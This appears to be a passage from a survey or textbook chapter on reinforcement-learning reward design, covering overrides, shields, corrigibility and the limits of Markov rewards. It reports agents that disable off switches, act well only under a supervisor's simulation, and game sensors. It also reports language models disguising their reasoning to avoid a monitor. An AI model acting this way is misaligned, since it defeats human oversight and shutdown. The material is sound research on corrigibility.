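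The identity is more convincing than the training results. Osei reports that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the final run still includes one penalty. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the run holding a piece it had picked up. The figures for the robot trained on the sensor alone are also inconsistent, because its final score of 23 is 3 above the starting 20 but the accounting lists a gain of 2. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the demonstrations.

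Adding the penalty combines the two kinds of reward. The sensor rewards a result, and the penalty penalises two ways of faking it. Osei had to know both ways in advance to write the penalty. If the robot could also push dirt under the bin, the sensor score would rise with no delivery and no penalty, and the identity would no longer hold.

### The case for each

Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A reward for results still applies when the goal moves or when the designer is wrong about how to reach it. It also lets the agent find methods that nobody could have demonstrated.

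Some of those methods are unwanted. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl got more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

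Rewarding actions can exclude unwanted methods and gives the agent feedback at every step. It suits tasks where the designer knows the right method and conditions will stay the same. However, the agent will reproduce the designer's mistakes, and further training will make it reproduce them more reliably.

Sometimes the method is also part of the goal. *Reward Function Design*, an essay about future AI systems, distinguishes preferences about how things end up from preferences about what happens on the way. Its example of the second kind is wanting humans to remain in control. A ranking of final states can't express this, because an AI could take control and hand it back before the end.

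Designers therefore need to know why they want to reward an action. If they think it will lead to a good result, the reward for it is a hint. Knox recommends writing a reward for the result first and keeping any hints in a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see if the agent is collecting hints without getting results. If people care about the action itself, it belongs in the true reward. For example, a penalty for pressing too hard on the patient's arm protects the patient without specifying how the robot should move.

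## When the action carried out is not the one the agent chose

A safety driver may grab the wheel of a self-driving car, or a worn joint may move a robot's arm less far than commanded. In both cases, the environment receives a different action from the one the agent chose. The standard MDP does not represent this difference, because P(s' | s,a) and R(s,a) use a single action a for both the chosen and the executed action. When the two differ, the designer has to decide which one to credit with the reward.

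Suppose a guard at the bridge turns the courier back on half of its attempts to cross. The courier then has to wait on the near bank, which gives a reward of 1. The bridge is in its original condition, so a successful crossing is still worth 8.

| Action | Value if learning credits the chosen action | Value if learning credits the executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 | 8 |
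| Road | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |

A courier that credits the chosen action takes the road and averages 6 per trip, while one that credits the executed action keeps heading for the bridge and averages 4.5. More training doesn't help the second courier, because each time the guard turns it back, it updates its estimate for waiting and leaves its estimate for the bridge at 8. But if the guard is there only during training, the second courier does better afterwards, averaging 8 per trip to the first courier's 6.

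The two couriers also treat the guard differently. If the courier can lock the guard out by giving up 0.5 of reward, crossing is worth 7.5. The courier that credits chosen actions locks the guard out, because 7.5 is more than 6. The other courier already values the bridge at 8, so it has no reason to give up any reward.

### A model with room for overrides

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) add to the MDP a function P_A(a | π,s), which gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a *modified-action MDP*, or MAMDP. An ordinary MDP is the case in which P_A(a | π,s) = π(a | s). The agent chooses the *virtual policy* π, and the policy actually carried out is the *empirical policy*. If the courier's virtual policy is "always take the bridge", its empirical policy is to take the bridge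 half the time and wait the other half.

P_A depends on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave elsewhere, or who inspects its neural network before letting it proceed. If the override depends only on the agent's choice in the current state, the designer can record the chosen action and treat the guard as part of the dynamics. The bridge's value of 4.5 is then an ordinary average over outcomes. But if the override depends on the agent's policy in other states, no dynamics of the form P(s' | s,a) can reproduce it.

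Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which learning can work against an override. An *adversarial state incentive* favours reaching states where overrides reduce the return less, for example by disabling an off switch. An *adversarial policy incentive* favours policies that avoid triggering the override in the current step, for example by looking harmless on inspection.

### What each learning rule converges to

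In an ordinary MDP, several training objectives lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that in a MAMDP they can lead to different policies.

*Evolution strategies* test many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. They use only the total a policy earns with the overrides in place, not its individual actions, so they maximise that total.

Q-learning updates the value of the executed action towards its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the supervisor would allow that best action. This calculation does not use P_A, so the learned values are those of the task without overrides.

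*Sarsa* is a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the agent's next action instead of the value of the best action. In a MAMDP, the next action can be either the one drawn from the agent's policy, as in *virtual Sarsa*, or the one the environment executes, as in *empirical Sarsa*.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | What it maximises | Adversarial incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
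| Evolution strategies | none | return with overrides | state and policy |
| Q-learning | the best | return without overrides | none |
| Virtual Sarsa | the one the policy chooses | return without overrides | none |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one executed | return with later overrides, ignoring any in the present step | state |

Suppose the courier starts at a depot, where it can take a ferry worth 5 or walk to the river and choose between the bridge and the road. There is no discounting. Q-learning values the river at 8, so the courier walks there, tries the bridge and averages 4.5. Empirical Sarsa would also try the bridge, but it values the river at only 4.5 because half of the actions executed there are waits, so it takes the ferry and gets 5. With the same reward function as the other two, an evolution strategy finds the best plan, walking to the river and taking the road for 6.

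The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the environment to execute every action in every state infinitely often. In an ordinary MDP, occasional random choices can usually ensure this, but an override can prevent it. If the guard always turned the courier back, the courier's estimate for the bridge would never change. A courier that began with an estimate of 10 would try the bridge forever and collect a reward of 1 each time.

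Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to converge to. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* gives an example with one state and three actions. The first action ends the run with a reward of 2, the second ends it with a reward of −2, and the third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces the third action with the second, but only when the policy chooses the third with certainty. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes the first action values the third at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it should switch to the third. Once it always chooses the third, the supervisor intervenes and that action is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so it should switch back. A policy that mixes the two isn't stable either, because the third action is still worth more than the first.

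Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it follows. This corrects an earlier explanation of why Q-learning ignores interruptions and ordinary Sarsa does not, a difference that Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2017 that Q-learning ignores interruptions because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about a policy other than the one it follows.

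### Experiments with a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task in which the agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In the simulation, completing the task gives a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent receives a reward of −3.

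Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages below follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance. The last row is for comparison.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit, but aborted | 0.6 |
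| Evolution strategy | real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | real | complete | complete | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy got the most reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw where doing so gave more reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. That is true as long as someone is watching and little is lost when a run is aborted.

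Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In a second task, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but 90% of its actions are then replaced by random moves, mostly away from the goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. A designer can get the desired behaviour in both tasks with Q-learning by treating the whisky's effect as part of the dynamics and the supervisor's intervention as an override, but must know in advance which interventions the agent should take into account.

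Policy-gradient methods fit neither group. In a further test, three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override favoured actions the policy rarely chose. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the first action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly chose the worst action, so that the override would execute the best, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, split its choices between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave open what REINFORCE optimises in general. Their results give some support to Turner's view that training on a reward need not produce an agent that maximises it.

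### Shields and masks

Engineers often place a *shield* between a robot and its environment, a program that replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare four ways of learning from a replaced action:

- credit the chosen action;
- credit the chosen action and subtract a penalty;
- credit the executed action;
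- learn from both the penalised choice and the executed action.

They trained a simulated quadrotor to hold its position, using five algorithms with ten runs each. On average, the penalty alone gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action helped when the shield moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, but did harm when the shield substituted a random safe action. The harm was greatest with PPO, which assumes its data come from its current policy.

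A penalty also changes the objective, as Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the guard turned the courier back only one time in ten, choosing the bridge would be worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, so the courier should take it. A penalty of 20 for each intervention would lower this to 5.3, making the road the better choice.

Leaving the penalty out causes a different problem, which Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. When a shield maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, they all have the same result, so the learner can't tell which is closest to being safe. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a severe case in CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where four of ten runs never learned. Their returns were between 8 and 32, against about 136 for the rest. In one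 failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the range of actions to a single action, and the learned value was almost flat across the whole range. A penalty that grows with the distance from the nearest allowed action gives the learner a direction to follow.

Markgraf and colleagues also compare treating the shield as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. The best achievable return is the same either way. Some methods with randomised policies even make identical updates, because they learn the values of states and never use the action to estimate them. Both approaches account for the shield, so neither reproduces the indifference of Q-learning in a MAMDP.

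Practitioners still differ on which action to credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the part of the agent that estimates values should learn from the executed action. *RECREG* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Recovery RL, treats the proposed action as if the environment had executed it.

The choice matters most if someone later removes the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) warned that the shield has to stay on after training, whether the agent punishes a blocked action or credits it with the reward of its replacement. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that, once the shield was removed, agents trained behind it without feedback on blocked actions did worse and broke the safety rules more often than agents trained without a shield.

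When an agent picks from a list of actions, *action masking* removes the unsafe ones before it chooses, so the action it chooses is always the one carried out. However, Q-learning with a mask usually takes the best next action from the permitted ones only, as Krasowski and colleagues describe. This brings back an incentive to get the mask switched off, which ordinary Q-learning lacks. If a mask closes the bridge, the masked learner values the river at 6 instead of 8, so it would give up as much as 2 to arrive there with the mask off.

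### Paying the agent for being stopped

Changing the learning rule doesn't help with an agent that plans using a full model of the overrides. *Indifference* methods change the reward instead, so that the agent gains nothing from how a particular event turns out. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, consider an agent that should pursue a reward R up to some step and a different reward R' afterwards. Just after the change, it receives a single compensating payment:

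C = V⋆(R) − V(R').

V⋆(R) is the most the agent could have expected under R from the point of the change, and V(R') is what it expects under R' with its own policy. Before the change, the agent expects V(R') + C, which equals V⋆(R), so it plans as if R would last for ever. After the change, it can no longer affect C, so it pursues R'.

For the courier, the guard's order replaces the goal of delivering, worth 8, with that of waiting, worth 1. The payment is 8 − 1 = 7. Choosing the bridge is now worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (1 + 7) = 8, and locking the guard out for 7.5 no longer pays. These are the values that Q-learning gives without any payment. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that Q-learning needs no correction, while Sarsa needs

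αγ[Q(s',a) − Q(s',a')],

where α is the learning rate, a is the action the policy would have taken next and a' the one that replaced it. Adding this term turns the empirical Sarsa update into the virtual one, so here a compensating reward and a change of learning rule are the same thing.

The main example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half of the visitors are adults, and appearances are right two times in three. A human checks 1% of the robot's unverified decisions, and each mistake found reduces the robot's reward by 1. Each drink served to someone with a wristband adds 1. Giving everybody a wristband yields an average reward of 0.99 per visitor, while giving one only to those who look old enough yields about 0.50. With the compensating payment, the reward from drinks no longer affects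 the first decision. Giving everybody a wristband then scores −0.005 and going by appearance scores −0.0033, so the robot goes by appearance.

A related method makes an agent act as if an event could never happen, by giving it a fixed reward whenever the event occurs. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the guard is on duty, and a guard on duty stops every attempt to cross. If the courier gets 3 on those days whatever it does, its expected reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 for the bridge and 4.5 for the road. The courier chooses the bridge, as it would if there were no guard. The method requires that the agent can't influence the event. If the courier could summon the guard and the fixed reward were 10, it would do so every day.

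### Where compensation falls short

Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the compensation has to match the agent's own estimates. If the courier believes the bridge is worth 9 and gets 7 for being stopped, it loses 1 each time and will give up some reward to avoid the guard. If it believes the bridge is worth 7, it gains 1 and will try to be stopped. The compensation is also unstable, because an agent that deleted C from its reward would expect neither a gain nor a loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R') to give the agent a small reason to keep C.

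Making an agent indifferent to an order also doesn't make it want the order to work. If the radio that carries the guard's orders breaks, the compensated courier has no reason to repair it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list this among the known failures of the method, along with two others: the agent need not make sure that the human gives the right instruction, and it need not avoid building other agents that resist shutdown. A later variant, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building such agents, but still no reason to keep the human informed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that a compensating reward based on what the agent expects once it has reached the off switch may not remove its incentive to bypass the switch.

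Extra assumptions can close some of these gaps. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that an agent with a similar correction term meets six criteria for being *corrigible*, which roughly means that it accepts correction and shutdown. One assumption is that the original reward itself gives the agent no incentive to manipulate the off switch.

A newer proposal, by Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the agent the option of refusing an order at no cost, then scores each action as if the agent had refused:

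score = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts.

Here Q is the expected return under the original goal and δ is a small bonus. The agent considers only the score of its present action, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. For the courier, refusing the guard's orders and crossing is worth 8, and locking the guard out is worth 7.5. With δ = 0.1, heading for the bridge and obeying scores 8.1, more than any alternative, although the courier will actually average 4.5. This result depends on there being no penalty for refusal. If each refusal carried a penalty of 2, heading for the bridge would score 8 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 = 7.1, because the guard gives its order on half of the attempts, and locking the guard out would score higher, at 7.6.

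Hudson proves that, if the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal, the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until the first order arrives. The method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds. In a test with language models, instructions based on the same idea sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

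*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of tasks in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It proves that no single reward whose discounted sum the agent maximises can meet all five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 across this class. The proof assumes a discount factor above 0, so it doesn't cover Hudson's agent. The paper's solution is to use several rewards in a strict order of priority, with the task reward last.

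## Goals that no reward of a given form can express

For some goals, no reward of the form R(s), R(s,a) or R(s,a,s') expresses what the designer wants. Researchers call such rewards *Markov* because they depend only on the latest step. The comparisons in the previous sections mostly relied on the assumption that one of the rewards did express what the designer wanted. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, stated in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

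### A return trip

Suppose the courier has to cross the river and come back, and its owner wants it to use the same route both ways. Assume for now that the bridge never fails. The rewards, after discounting, are x_B or x_R for going out by bridge or road, and y_B or y_R for coming back. Writing BR for "out by bridge, back by road",

J(BB) + J(RR) = x_B + y_B + x_R + y_R = J(BR) + J(RB).

If BB and RR both ranked above BR and RB, the left-hand side would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward expresses the owner's wish.

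This proof works only if the first choice doesn't affect whether or when the courier makes the second. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* states that no Markov reward can express the goal, whatever the dynamics or discount factor. Every finite task has a deterministic policy that is optimal in all states. For this goal, that policy would have to be BB or RR, say BB. If RR isn't optimal in every state, changing one of its two choices gives a policy that is at least as good, but that policy uses different routes and should rank lower. If RR is also optimal in every state, both routes are optimal on both banks, so BR and RB are optimal too, although they should rank lower.

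### Finding a reward when one exists

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three ways to state a task without a reward:

- a set of acceptable policies, such as BB and RR;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ordering of runs of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or at least the halfway point within 20".

For each kind, the paper proves that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. Abel and Ho restate the theorem too strongly, as if every finite environment had such a task. In an environment with a single state, for example, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

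The same paper gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. Compute each acceptable policy's visit counts. Given these, every condition on returns is linear in the unknown rewards.
2. List the "fringe", meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
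4. Use linear programming to find the rewards, within some limit on their size, that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is 0, no reward expresses the task.

Comparing with the fringe is enough because a series of improving changes, each in one state, leads from any policy to an optimal one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through the fringe, so some fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy. On the return trip, the fringe consists of BR and RB, and ε must be 0 by the equation above.

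The running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, which can be very long. For example, a full ranking of the deterministic policies for 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion entries. If the designer may use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, such as 0 and 1, the policy-ordering problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Some tasks become expressible if acceptable policies may differ in return. Suppose the owner wants the courier to use the bridge at least once. If BB, BR and RB all have the same return, the equation gives RR that return too. But a reward of 1 for each bridge crossing, without discounting, gives BB a return of 2, BR and RB a return of 1, and RR a return of 0, so every acceptable policy has a higher return than the unacceptable one. Tests on random sets of policies used small environments, usually with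 four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. More sets were expressible under this looser requirement, and fewer were when the acceptable policies differed widely from each other.

### Memory

The designer can use state augmentation again to remove the obstacle on the return trip, by splitting the far bank into two states, one for arriving by bridge and one for arriving by road. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for going back the way the courier came and 0 otherwise, so BB and RR have a discounted return of γ and the other two have a return of 0.

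A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the task, changes state when certain events occur, and gives rewards for these changes. *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds such machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, notes that a reward that depends on history becomes Markov once the machine's state is added to the environment's state. The policy then chooses actions based on both states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory for standard algorithms to work.

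This can save a lot of memory. After 20 crossings, a full record of the courier's routes has about a million possible values, but a machine that checks whether the courier always used the same route needs to remember only the first route and whether the courier has since used the other one. Checking whether the courier used both routes equally often is harder because the machine has to count.

### Five conditions for a Markov reward

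Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which goals have a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. Four of their conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: of any two distributions A and B, one is at least as good as the other.
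- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these guarantee a utility u for each history such that the preferred of two distributions over histories is the one with the higher expected utility. The designer can already turn u into a reward of sorts by rewarding the agent with the change in u at every step, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened before.

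The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes that dependence. Expressed in terms of u, it requires that for any first step t and any continuations A and B,

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The first step may weaken the preference between A and B or remove it, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five conditions exactly when there is a Markov reward r with u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The proof has a machine-checked version in the language Lean. The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, so it covers more goals than a fixed γ does. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had derived a similar formula from the assumption that preferences have no memory.

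The return trip violates the fifth condition. After going out by bridge, the owner prefers to come back by bridge, so u(back by bridge) must exceed u(back by road). After going out by road, the owner prefers to come back by road, so the reverse must hold.

### Limits on risk and goals that can't be compared

A sensible-sounding goal can easily violate independence. Suppose the bridge again fails once in fifty crossings. The owner earns 10 from a safe bridge crossing, 6 from the road, and nothing from a fall or from staying. The owner wants the highest average earnings with a fall on at most 1% of trips, and ranks any policy that breaks this limit below any that keeps it.

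| Policy | Average earnings | Chance of a fall | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9.8 | 2% | no |
| Road | 6 | 0% | yes |
| Bridge half the time, otherwise stay | 4.9 | 1% | yes |
| Road half the time, otherwise stay | 3 | 0% | yes |

The owner prefers the road to the bridge, but prefers an equal mixture of the bridge and staying to an equal mixture of the road and staying. This violates independence. Continuity also fails, because staying ranks between the road and the bridge, yet no mixture of the road and the bridge is exactly as good as staying. A mixture with more than 50% bridge breaks the limit and ranks below staying, while any other mixture earns at least 6 and ranks above it.

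The best policy takes the bridge half the time and the road the other half, for an average of 7.9. No Markov reward can make this policy better than both pure ones, because its expected return is the average of theirs. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many biological goals have this structure, such as gathering food while keeping risk survivable. They accept that several drives aren't a problem in themselves, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can record whatever changes their weights.

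Critics also dispute completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals that involve incomparable values. In a standard example, someone may be unable to rank two outcomes that differ in justice and mercy, yet not consider them equally good. Hamidi and Deacon add that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that there is no fact about which is better. That is a good reason not to describe evolution as maximising one quantity, but it doesn't show that a single grasshopper lacks a ranking of its own options.

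People's choices often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave when pursuing a goal is separate from whether the goal can be stated rationally.

### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when one reward can replace several. They require it to reproduce the whole ordering of policies, because training rarely reaches the best one. Their first theorem states that if any single reward does this, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The following goals are therefore out of reach, apart from degenerate cases:

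- maximise one reward and use the next only to break ties;
- maximise whichever expected return is smallest;
- reach as many thresholds as possible;
- maximise one return while keeping another above a minimum.

Suppose the courier serves two villages, can visit one per day, and should maximise the smaller of their expected numbers of deliveries. Always visiting the same village scores 0, while choosing by coin toss scores 0.5 per day. Under a single reward, the coin toss's return would be the average of the returns for the two fixed choices, so the coin toss can't rank above both.

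The result is weaker if the designer only cares about which policy is best. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one, for instance by giving a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for any other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an example in which no reward singles out a given policy. The two are consistent because the example compares returns from the starting state, and the policy differs from a rival only in a state that neither reaches, so their returns are always equal. Using the 1-or-0 reward also requires the designer to know the right action in every state, and so to have already solved the task.

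### Risk and possibility

An owner who dislikes risk may value total earnings G at √G. Suppose each of two crossings can earn 0 or 4, without discounting. Earning 4 on the second crossing adds 2 to the owner's utility if the first earned nothing, but only √8 − √4 ≈ 0.83 if the first earned 4. A Markov reward must be the same in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs alike, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No Markov reward can therefore express any of the standard formulas for risk aversion.

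The theorem also covers runs that the dynamics make impossible. If the possible runs form a tree, so that no state can be reached in two ways, the designer can assign any value to each complete run. A single river crossing is such a case, which is why the capped reward in the earlier section on risk worked without extra memory. Writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward may produce different behaviour in other environments.

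Bowling and colleagues describe a two-step example in which an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its score is the average total minus λ times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1. The second plan is better when λ is above 2, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it. If the state includes the first reward, an ordinary reward function can make this plan optimal. That function still can't reproduce the score's whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With λ = 1, a certain 10 scores higher than a certain 9, but the order reverses when each is mixed with an even chance of 0, since 10 or 0 scores −20 and 9 or 0 scores −15.75.

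A third class of goals concerns what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose crossing the bridge is fine when it carries traffic both ways and wrong when it is one-way. The courier experiences the same state, action and outcome as it crosses in either case, so one reward can't be right for both bridges, although a suitable reward exists for each. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable reward for any given set of dynamics, but that no single reward works for all dynamics unless the task didn't really depend on them.

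Modal goals can justify the extra effort when a simulator is inaccurate. An instruction to avoid states close to danger may work better than an instruction to avoid danger itself, because the simulator may underestimate how often those states lead to danger.

### Strict priorities

Someone may consider a fall so bad that no saving in time could justify any chance of it. With a penalty of L for falling and a probability q that the bridge fails, the bridge has a higher expected reward than the road whenever q is below 4/(10 + L). This threshold is 4% for L = 90 and about four in a million for L = 1,000,000. With any finite penalty, the courier will still accept some risk of falling.

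*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a result that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Without continuity, the other three axioms of expected utility still lead to expected utilities, but each is a list of numbers. Two lists are compared by their first numbers, then by their second numbers if the first are tied, and so on. If there is one kind of unacceptable outcome and preferences between safe outcomes satisfy continuity, two numbers are enough. A safe outcome has utility (0, u) and the unacceptable one has utility (−1, 0). The road is then worth (0, 6) and the bridge (−0.02, 9.8), so the courier takes the road however rarely the bridge fails. In tasks with many steps, rewards earned before a disaster don't count.

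Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such tasks, like ordinary MDPs, have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Tasks with a limit on average risk lack this property, as the half-and-half courier shows. However, they assume in the proof that both numbers are discounted, but the probability of safety in their main construction is not discounted.

Under strict priority, the courier would never leave home if the road also had a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and staying had none. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. They add that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. With the original bridge, for example, any penalty above 190 keeps the courier on the road.

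### How much a richer state can absorb

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can answer many of these examples by adding the relevant history to the state. This works when the only obstacle is that the reward can't depend on past events.

| Goal | Condition it violates | Does more memory solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Return by the same route | temporal γ-indifference | yes, by recording the route |
| Maximise the expected square root of total earnings | temporal γ-indifference | yes, by recording earnings so far |
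| Never accept any chance of a fall | continuity | no, but two ranked rewards do |
| Keep the average risk of a fall below 1% | independence and continuity | no |
| Maximise the smaller of two expected returns | independence | no |
| Serve values that can't be compared | completeness | no |

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* warns that rewards that depend on an agent's whole history may be impractical to learn, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and an agent rarely sees the same one twice.

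Goals in the last rows need a different objective or algorithm, and some already exist for priorities, constraints and aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining several expected returns in any smooth formula and following its gradient. No single replacement covers every goal. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy orderings they can produce, in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They suspect that the most expressive ones are impractical to optimise in general. Reward machines, temporal logic (formulas such as "eventually reach the goal and never fall") and long-run average reward can each express some task that the other two can't. Subramani and colleagues also point out that many methods for learning a reward from people assume a Markov reward, so these methods will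 learn the wrong goal from anyone whose goal a Markov reward can't express.

Abel and Ho propose that rewards are a language for preferences. On this view, expressive power is one of several qualities of that language. Markov rewards express less than some alternatives, but the Bellman equation makes them easy to compute with. Abel and Ho also ask how goals combine. For example, one rat might want a large cheese and a small one to its left, while another wants the large cheese and a small one to its right. Averaging the rats' best paths may lead straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, but combining the goals before planning gives a path that collects all three.

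### Rewards that depend only on observations

In the examples so far, the reward could depend on the true state. A reward that depends only on images from a robot's camera can express fewer goals. Suppose the designer assigns a reward of x to a view of the far bank and y to a view from under the water. The courier can take the bridge, jump into the river, or hold a photograph of the far bank in front of its camera. The photograph earns x and jumping earns y. Taking the bridge has an expected reward of 0.98x + 0.02y, because the courier ends up under the water 2% of the time. This always lies between x and y, so no choice of x and y makes crossing the bridge better than both alternatives.

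Turner's essay *against rewards over observations* develops this problem for farsighted, capable agents. In one example, the reward is a weighted sum of the pixel values from the agent's camera. Unless all the weights are zero, the reward is highest when every pixel with a positive weight is at its maximum and every pixel with a negative weight is at its minimum. An agent that can control what its camera sees does best by keeping such a picture in front of the camera forever. Turner concludes that every reward in this class, apart from the trivial one, would lead such an agent to disaster.

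The same reward can be harmless in another environment. If a robot can only walk around a room, rewarding it for blue pixels makes it look at blue objects. If it can also paint, it may paint everything blue. Turner therefore argues that one can't tell what a reward encourages without considering the environment's dynamics. Weighted sums of pixels are a very narrow class of rewards, and the disaster requires an agent with almost complete control over its surroundings. But a more sophisticated reward for single images has the same basic weakness, because a black image could come from a covered lens or a burnt-out building. Scoring long sequences of images gives the designer more information.

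A different problem is that a reward that depends on hidden facts can be impossible to learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example. In simplified form, one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent never sees the reward and both buttons produce the same observation. If each button is equally likely to be the right one, every policy averages 0.5 per press, while an agent that knew which button was right would get 1.

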